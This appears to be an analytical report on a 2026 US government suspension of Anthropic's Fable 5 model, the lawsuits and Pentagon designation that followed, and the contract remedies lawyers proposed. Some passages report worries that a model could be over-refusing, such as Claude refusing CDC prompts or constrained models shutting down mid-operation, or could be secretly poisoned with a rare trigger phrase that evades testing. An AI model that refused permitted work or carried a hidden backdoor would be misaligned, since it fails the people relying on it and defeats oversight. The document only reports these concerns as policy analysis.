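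The law firm Steptoe saw the same staffing problem for international law practices, and Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 withdrawal highlights geopolitical risk* treated the shutdown as a warning to the legal profession, which had come to depend on a few AI suppliers.

Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) cites a Forbes report that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded to its Pro, Max or Team plans between 9 and 14 June, provided they cancelled by 20 June. If the report is accurate, the offer went further than Anthropic's consumer terms seem to require, and even covered people who upgraded in the two days after Fable 5 became unavailable. There is no comparable report of refunds for businesses that used the API, though most would have stopped paying for Fable 5 as soon as their requests failed.

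### Thirty days of stored prompts

Fable 5's customers also gave up some privacy by letting Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, and a refund could not restore it. A company that used the model on 12 June could expect Anthropic to hold that day's data until about 12 July, although the model was unavailable for most of that time.

For some businesses, this meant breaking or renegotiating their own promises. Suppose an accounting firm had told clients that no AI supplier would store their records. It would have needed new consent from those clients before using Fable 5, and would then have had access for only three days. A competitor that had refused the condition would have lost nothing on 12 June.

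AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still describes a system that AWS's operators cannot look into, but adds exceptions for particular models. AWS stores those models' inputs and outputs to detect abuse. Bedrock customers must opt in before they use Anthropic's models. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, AWS kept that requirement in September 2026 but removed a reference to the data-processing agreement that had governed transfers to Anthropic. A company therefore has to keep checking its host's terms as well as Anthropic's.

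Data retention is one of the terms a customer accepts to use a model, and a customer that bargains only over fees may overlook it. A fair contract could at least require a supplier that withdraws a model to delete stored data early, except for particular records it needs for an investigation. Anthropic's business terms require each side to destroy the other's confidential information on request, with exceptions for legal duties and backups, but it is unclear how that duty fits with a 30-day retention rule.

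### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the order on 23 June, is a small company in San Jose that sells AI software to lawyers. Lawyers upload case documents, and the software drafts pleadings and motions, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. for Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Legion was using Fable 5 to build and run its product. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have applied to them even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

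Legion sued the US government in the federal court in Washington, DC, and The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* lists Lutnick among the defendants. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the government from enforcing the order during the case. It relied on the 2018 export act, the emergency powers act that underlies most sanctions, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn unlawful agency decisions. The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act was difficult because the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from that kind of review.

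The complaint describes a "contractual right and license to access and use Fable 5", as quoted by MLex. If Legion was on Anthropic's standard terms, this right was weak, since Anthropic could suspend any part of its services when it reasonably believed that the law required it to. But Legion was suing the government rather than enforcing the contract. It had to show that the order had injured it, and losing access it was paying for is good evidence of that.

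The available reports do not explain why Legion left Anthropic out of the case, but the contract suggests several reasons. Anthropic had a strong excuse, Legion could not have claimed lost profits under the standard terms, and a claim for money would have gone to private arbitration. Above all, Legion wanted the model back, and no court would have ordered Anthropic to supply it while the export order was in force. Anthropic did not publicly support the suit. When asked about it, the company repeated that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly.

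Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", and argued that a company could not regain the competitive ground it lost during a suspension. Courts usually require irreparable harm before they grant a preliminary injunction, which partly explains the language. The claim is hard to accept in full. Legion had used Fable 5 for at most three days, and Opus 4.8 was still available. Its competitors had also lost Fable 5, so they could not have used it to get ahead. Legion would have been worse off against its competitors under a narrower shutdown, because firms with only American developers would have kept the model.

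Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, made a better argument outside court when he asked what would prevent the government from doing the same to "another company, like OpenAI". That possibility was a reason for a court to rule on the order even if this suspension was short.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. That gave Legion most of what it had asked for, since the reported parts of its complaint do not seek compensation. No ruling in the case is publicly known. Courts sometimes decide a case even after the government withdraws the action being challenged, if the action was short-lived and is likely to recur against the same party. Legion could have pointed out that Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again. Legion got its model back, but it apparently bore its own losses from those 18 days.

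### What lawyers now propose

To give customers warning, the US law firm Spencer Fane recommends in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that a supplier confirm when it signs a contract that its models face no pending or threatened export action, and promise to report promptly if that changes. In June, this promise would have led to a dispute, because the White House and a source close to Anthropic disagree about whether officials had threatened export controls before the launch. If the duty began only with the government's call on the Friday afternoon, customers would have had a few hours to prepare. Forrester notes that the law may forbid a supplier from giving any notice. The clause is still worth having, mostly because a few hours is enough for customers to save their work and switch to a model they have already tested.

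Customers would gain more from *fee abatement*, a reduction or pause in their payments while the model is unavailable. Spencer Fane notes that the 18-day suspension was too long for ordinary service credits and too short to trigger most termination rights. The firm suggests remedies that increase with time, starting with notice and lower fees, then help with migration, and finally a right to leave. Tokmakov would not require the supplier to give service credits for an interruption with a legal cause, but would count the lost days towards the customer's right to terminate and suspend fees after a stated period. Bristows adds a fee reduction for customers who have to use a weaker model. This would have mattered in June, when many customers still had a service but not the one they had chosen.

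The supplier should give up those fees, because it can repair the jailbreak and negotiate with officials, and its customers can do neither. But refunds also make a developer slower to pause when it should. In the earlier model, adding $2m of refunds to the developer's daily loss would raise the expected harm at which it pauses voluntarily from $50m a day to $70m. If a contract requires refunds for voluntary pauses but not for compulsory ones, the developer has a further reason to wait for an order. Tokmakov's wording removes that further reason by letting customers leave with a refund "whatever the cause". Governments would have to deal with the delay caused by refunds themselves, since customers have no reason to subsidise a pause.

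Another proposal is to require suppliers to provide a tested substitute. Tokmakov recommends that the contract describe what the service does, such as summarising documents to a stated standard, rather than which model it uses. A supplier that loses one model then has to provide another. He calls substitution clauses "the most valuable sentence of June", but gives no example of a company that one saved. The clause also needs to set a minimum quality, or the supplier could replace a leading model with one two generations old.

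A customer can also prepare its own substitute. If the invented firm pays by use, it could spend $2,000 a month keeping a second model tested and ready. If that model preserved 80% of its sales for the same fees, an 18-day suspension would cost the firm $21,600 instead of $122,000. The substitute would save money on average if the firm expects at least a one-in-four chance of such a suspension each year. A substitute from the same developer is cheaper to test and would have worked in June, because the order named only two models, but it would fail if the government acted against the developer as a whole.

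The hardest contract terms to write are those that cover a weakened product. Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did, so when customers regained access to Fable 5, it was slightly worse than before. Spencer Fane suggests that the contract state whether safeguards required by a government count as a material change to the service. OpenAI's duty to notify customers when an update materially reduces functionality is a partial model. But "material" is open to dispute, so the parties could agree in advance on a few hundred ordinary tasks and run them before and after each change. If the share of blocked tasks rose by more than a stated amount, the customer could end the contract or pay less.

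The National Law Review lists "model rollback", a return to an earlier version, among the standard remedies for a bad update. Rollback would not have helped here, because the government had objected to the earlier version. A price cut or a right to end the contract would work, since neither requires the supplier to remove a safeguard.

Few customers will get all of the proposed clauses. Bristows finds that suppliers negotiate when a deal is large or strategic enough, which excludes most of the businesses that accept Anthropic's terms online. Those businesses can already leave whenever they like, and if they pay by use, they owe little when a model disappears. The clauses matter most to companies in the middle, which have built a product on one model and committed to a large annual spend in return for a discount. Such a company should probably bargain first for fee abatement and for the freedom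 to spend its commitment on other models, since both are easy to measure and don't depend on who was to blame.

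## When the government wants fewer restrictions: the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's other dispute with the government was about a contract term from the start. The Pentagon wanted an *any-lawful-use clause*, which lets a government customer use a model for any purpose the law permits. Anthropic would agree only with exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which fire without human involvement.

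### Two limits the Pentagon had already accepted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 they have had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, described the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but they always ruled out the two disputed uses. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200m over two years.

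That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all limits on use by the department and its contractors. Anthropic dropped all but two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering that every department contract for AI services include a clause allowing any lawful use.

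Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. They exchanged emails and draft wording from December until early March, with a gap over the holidays. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) attributes the gap partly to Amodei's illness. Lin found the private exchange respectful throughout, which makes it harder to blame what followed on a breakdown in the talks.

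### Who should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool

The Pentagon's first argument is about who has authority over the military. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws, and commanders answer to both, but nobody elected Amodei. Officials saw no reason why a company that sells software should have more say than a company that sells missiles, which does not choose the targets. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

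There is also a practical argument against limits stated in general terms. They leave some cases unclear, and a commander may discover one at the worst moment. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions in December, but only if the department called the company in real time to request them. If missiles were approaching a ship faster than its crew could approve each shot, no navy would want its defence to depend on reaching Anthropic by phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, but this one would be enough to worry a commander. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but it wanted to make that decision itself.

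Anthropic based most of its argument on its knowledge of Claude. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous missions reliably. The company that tests a model knows its failures better than the buyer does. On surveillance, he warned that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended, and that AI made possible things that existing law "was not written to address". He publicly accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

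He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer is a good answer to the charge of seizing a veto, because a supplier has no veto over a customer that can buy elsewhere. The answer would be weaker if only Anthropic could do the work, or if every capable supplier insisted on the same limits, but Hegseth himself indicated that neither was true. He told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

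Existing law does not forbid either use outright, so the two versions of the contract would permit different things. The law restricts wiretaps and searches, but agencies have bought location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Human analysts can read only a small part of that material. A model could combine millions of purchased records into a profile of each person, and every step might be legal. Pentagon policy since 2012 has required appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and a defense secretary can rewrite it.

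Anthropic's exceptions would therefore have added real protection. That gave Anthropic a reason to insist on them, but it also supports the Pentagon's complaint that a company was adding rules Congress had not passed.

The exceptions differ in how hard they are to defend. The limit on weapons depends on a claim about reliability that joint tests could check and that might one day stop being true. The limit on surveillance depends on a judgement about how a democracy should treat its citizens, and better software would increase the danger. Congress is the right body to make that judgement. Until it does, a supplier that considers the use wrong can fairly decline to sell for it, provided the government remains free to buy from someone else.

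### What rival suppliers accepted

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon on the terms Anthropic had refused. In a memo to staff, which The Information later published and Lin quotes, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". Amodei was writing about a rival on the day he lost the customer, so his description is weak evidence of what OpenAI signed.

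Hegseth's January policy applied to every AI supplier, including Google. It shows what the Pentagon asked for, but not what each company signed or whether any of them kept an exception in different words. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

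How a supplier enforces a limit matters as much as the wording. Anthropic's two exceptions were only promises. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If an officer had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from press reports.

Suppose a supplier agrees to any lawful use but runs its own classifier, which blocks requests to select human targets. If the Pentagon can have the classifier turned off, the classifier protects only against careless or disobedient staff, and Amodei's phrase is unkind but roughly fair. If the Pentagon cannot, the supplier has more control over operations than Anthropic ever had. Blocking only unlawful requests would not solve this problem, because whether a strike or a search is lawful usually depends on facts that are not in the prompt.

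### From a deadline to a designation

On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept any lawful use of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Under that 1950 law, the government can make companies give priority to defence orders.

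These threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the other treats it as too important to lose. The contradiction alone does not prove bad faith, because a negotiator may list every available form of pressure. But a supply-chain designation requires a finding that a danger exists, and Lin treated the contradiction as evidence that Hegseth had not made that finding honestly. The government never used the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government can use it to force a developer to accept new terms of use.

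Amodei answered publicly on Thursday that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

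A little over an hour later, Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic. He also announced in a post that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, so the post, read literally, would have made them choose between working with the Pentagon and selling Claude.

Michael then finished a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, the same day he described Anthropic as hostile and an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

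### The two laws and what they barred

A *supply-chain risk designation* is a US government finding that bars a supplier's products from certain government work. Hegseth relied on two laws that allow such a designation.

In 2010, Congress passed what is now section 3252 of Title 10 because it feared that enemies could hide malicious code in technology the Pentagon buys. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. The law applies to sensitive military systems and does not let the secretary bind other agencies or forbid contractors' unrelated business.

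Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is rarely used, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The section's definition of risk is wider because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company challenging an exclusion under this law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts.

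| Measure | What it barred | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | All use of Anthropic's products by federal agencies | Lin stopped agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any business between Anthropic and companies that work for the military | Lin struck it down; the government conceded that no law authorised it |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Lin struck it down |
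| Section 4713 designation | Claude in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Only the section 4713 designation still binds contractors. A firm that makes logistics software for both the army and supermarkets can keep Claude in the supermarket version, but it needs another model for the army version.

### Could Anthropic switch off or alter a model in use?

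In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. On 17 March he told the court that this was "reasonably likely". The fear would be well founded for a model on Anthropic's own servers, since the company took Fable 5 offline in under five hours in June.

Anthropic hands Claude Gov over to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and the model then runs on systems that Anthropic does not control. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector work, gave evidence that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The model does not change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

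The government did not rebut this. A week later, Michael filed another declaration that left out the claim about a shutdown, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" (the Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War). The lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of the model.

That worry is harder to dismiss, because testers can try only a sample of prompts, and a model trained to misbehave on one rare phrase could pass. Judge Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the limits of testing apply to every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than the others. The Pentagon could also keep using a version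 it had already tested, though it would fall behind.

The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic in particular. Apart from the negotiations and the press coverage, Michael's main evidence was that an Anthropic executive, talking to another software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. This is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, because a company planning to do so secretly would do better to sign the contract quietly than to argue about its terms for three months.

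The more realistic danger is an ordinary, open refusal at the wrong moment, which could hurt an operation as much as a shutdown. In a similar case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners then worked on a fix. But such refusals usually appear on ordinary prompts, so testing should find most of them, and a customer that finds too many can reject that version of the model.

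### Who paid for the break

The boycott threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue than the loss of the contract did. The contract's full value of $200m is little more than the company's average revenue for a single day in the third quarter of 2026. Over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

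Anthropic told Lin that if the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its Pentagon-related revenue, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the designation has already cost it billions. There is better evidence that Anthropic forecast losses of that size than that it has already incurred them. Lin suspended the measures before her within a month, and Anthropic warned only of possible losses in its prospectus.

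Federal agencies had to act within days. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, removed Claude from its shared AI service that same Friday. Over the next week, the Treasury stopped using Claude, Homeland Security set up firewall blocks, and the office that manages nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that relied on it. Health department staff had to work out what depended on Claude and what could replace it. There is no public total for the cost, and some of the work of switching may have been wasted. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency were deploying Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing for other agencies to use it.

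The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported Michael as saying that the change was about two-thirds complete by June. The Pentagon is unlikely to return as a customer, whatever the courts finally decide. Lin herself left it free to choose another supplier.

Some contractors had to rebuild products because of the dispute, although they had no part in it. Code that Claude helped write is harder to replace than the model itself, because it stays in the product after the contractor closes its account. Four trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on such code, and that customers had ended contracts and frozen partnerships. In the Washington case, TechNet (2026) and the other associations argued that this harm had no justified connection to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

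After the two courts issued conflicting orders in the spring, Matt Schruers, who heads one of those associations, complained of "substantial business uncertainty", Sentinel Colorado reported. Contractors risked wasting money if they removed Claude too early and losing their place on a defence contract if they waited. Many would have removed it to be safe, so the boycott could partly work even while a court was blocking it.

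### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In San Francisco on 26 March, Lin (2026) suspended the measures challenged before her and restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, but did not require the Pentagon to buy anything. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and both sides then asked that court to wait for the decision in the Washington case.

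On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control over how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. His claim was premature because the judges had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful.

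Lin gave her final decision on 27 August and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment test she applied, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

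Lin inferred the motive from the officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The limits themselves had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.

She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice or chance to answer. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts by an adversary, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. His notices to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure, such as ending the contract. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the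 time.

Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken either no action or no final action.

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform authorised work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. On retaliation, the majority held that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract terms, not from its speech (Reason, 2026, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation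 Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The difference between the laws explains part of the disagreement. The law Lin applied required an adversary, whereas the Washington majority could rely on the wider definition in section 4713. The majority also deferred much more than Lin did to the Pentagon's judgement of a new technology. It is doubtful that "manipulate" covers a supplier that openly builds limits into its product, since the word follows "sabotage" in a law about security threats. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's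 words suggest that it had other threats in mind.

The different definitions cannot explain why the courts disagreed about motive. The timing helps each side. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and demanded that Anthropic accept the clause, not that Amodei stop talking. This supports the Washington majority. But Amodei had already criticised AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in a January essay and a newspaper interview, and Michael listed hostile publicity among his reasons for the designation. Officials probably acted on both the refusal and the publicity. If so, the case depends on whether they would have gone as far if the refusal had stayed private, and Lin was right that the government offered little proof that they would have.

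If the threat was about the clause, the government used a finding about sabotage to win a commercial negotiation. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that it would still have signed a contract with the supposed saboteur. Government lawyers also told Lin that Anthropic might alter its model whatever contract it had signed. By that reasoning, accepting the clause would not have removed the danger that justified the designation.

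The Washington ruling also matters for developers other than Anthropic. If a supplier's insistence on limits gives the Pentagon reasonable grounds to fear manipulation, the Pentagon could designate any developer that refuses a clause allowing any lawful use. A developer that refused would then risk exclusion from every contractor's Pentagon work, as well as the loss of its own contract.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against Lin's August ruling. In September, Michael announced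 that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). He was correct under section 4713, and contractors must keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon unless the full court changes the result.

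## How the order was lifted and who decides next time

Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court but settled with the Commerce Department by negotiation. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei's hands-off role reduced friction.

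Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. They reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic thought impossible, so the talks could have stalled for months. The officials evidently accepted less, since nobody claims that Anthropic's new classifier stops every jailbreak.

### The letters of 26 and 30 June

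On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that the work had "yielded significant progress" and let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies. About 200 firms had used Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier that month, so many of them, including the foreign members, still had no access.

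Lutnick therefore released Mythos 5, the product with fewer safeguards, first. This makes more sense as a way to keep the model from the wrong people than as a protection against jailbreaks, which Mythos 5 users hardly need. Axios reported that Commerce had assessed "diversion risks", and a hundred known organisations are easier to watch than the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in a second letter on Tuesday 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own products the next day, and Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

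Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the department's concerns, particularly about foreign nationals. A user in Toronto could use Fable 5 on 1 July, just as on 11 June. If foreign access was acceptable once Anthropic had changed a classifier and made some promises, the ban on foreigners was probably a way to get those concessions.

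### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick listed three commitments in his letter of 30 June, according to Spencer Fane and DW. Anthropic had agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic published a longer version the same day. The company promised to give government testers expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, and to assign engineers to work with them. It would tell officials about significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and send them its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also promised staff and "a significant compute allocation" for joint research, and help in developing a voluntary industry standard.

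Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, so some of this was not new. The company gave no figures for how early it would give access or how much computing power it would set aside.

None of the published promises covers the situation of 12 June, when officials wanted a model taken down and Anthropic disagreed. The closest is a promise to start preliminary countermeasures immediately against the most severe jailbreaks "upon confirmation of severity". But the two sides disagreed about severity in June, and Anthropic did not say who would confirm it.

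Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. On 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the controls if circumstances changed. Four days later he added that Commerce could also act "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The commitments are vague, and Commerce alone decides whether Anthropic has kept them.

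### What each side gained

Anthropic got both products back before its share sale, without publicly admitting that Fable 5 had been unsafe. Bove describes the result as a return to where things stood two weeks earlier. That is true of the products, but Anthropic now had to operate under a standing threat.

The government obtained promises of early access and information that it had no clear power to demand. It also avoided defending the 12 June letter in court. Officials could present the outcome as cooperation, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the government and the private sector had "worked together in a way we have never seen before".

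Neither side consulted customers about the settlement or promised to warn them if the controls returned. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic let subscribers on its Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans use up to half of their weekly usage limits on it until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. Anthropic did not describe this week of access as compensation, and it announced nothing similar for businesses that pay by use.

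### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's first letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that described a gentler system. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set it up. The NSA would develop a secret test of models' hacking abilities, and its director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to do three things:

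- ask the government whether a model in development was covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to select those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might wait longer. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

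A developer can decline to join but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes how much official machinery it creates.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This stops officials from using the section as a basis for licensing, but does not forbid them to require a licence under another law. Section 5 preserves every power agencies already have, and Lutnick relied on export law. His letter was hard to reconcile with the policy Trump had just announced, but it probably did not breach the order.

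Even if it had, Anthropic could not have sued on that basis, because section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer therefore cannot rely on section 3(c) in court to resist a demand, though it can still quote the section to reporters.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

Spencer Fane argues that Lutnick's order made the voluntary system "coercive in practice", because developers now know what may happen if they don't cooperate. The claim is wrong if read literally, because Anthropic could not have refused to take part. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* notes that nothing in the executive order was yet operating on 12 June. Anthropic had also reportedly told officials about Fable 5 before the launch. If so, early contact with the government did not protect the company, which is a reason to doubt the benefits of joining the voluntary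 system.

The best evidence for the claim is what OpenAI did two weeks later. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

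OpenAI agreed to a *staged release*, a launch that begins with a few approved users and widens later. It opened a limited preview on 26 June. CAISI examined the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that everyone would get GPT-5.6 on 9 July, a delay of 13 days.

The two sides' descriptions of the arrangement differ from press reports. OpenAI wrote that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent officials a list. But TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. If officials could reject customers, OpenAI was in effect operating under a licence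 for those 13 days, though no law required one.

When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Both statements can be correct, because Commerce had required a licence for Fable 5 but never did for GPT-5.6. Even without a licence requirement, though, some OpenAI customers could not get GPT-5.6 in late June.

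According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It also said that a staggered launch was not its preferred method. In a passage quoted by Mayer Brown, it described the preview as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". These statements suggest that OpenAI could have refused but thought it unwise.

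Even a developer that is sure its model is safe could save money by agreeing to a staged release. Suppose, using invented figures, that a staged release costs $2m a day for 13 days, or $26m, and that a compulsory shutdown after the launch costs $5m a day for 18 days, or $90m. The developer saves money by agreeing if refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than about 29 percentage points. Before 12 June, a developer might have put that increase near zero, but afterwards it had to take the possibility seriously.

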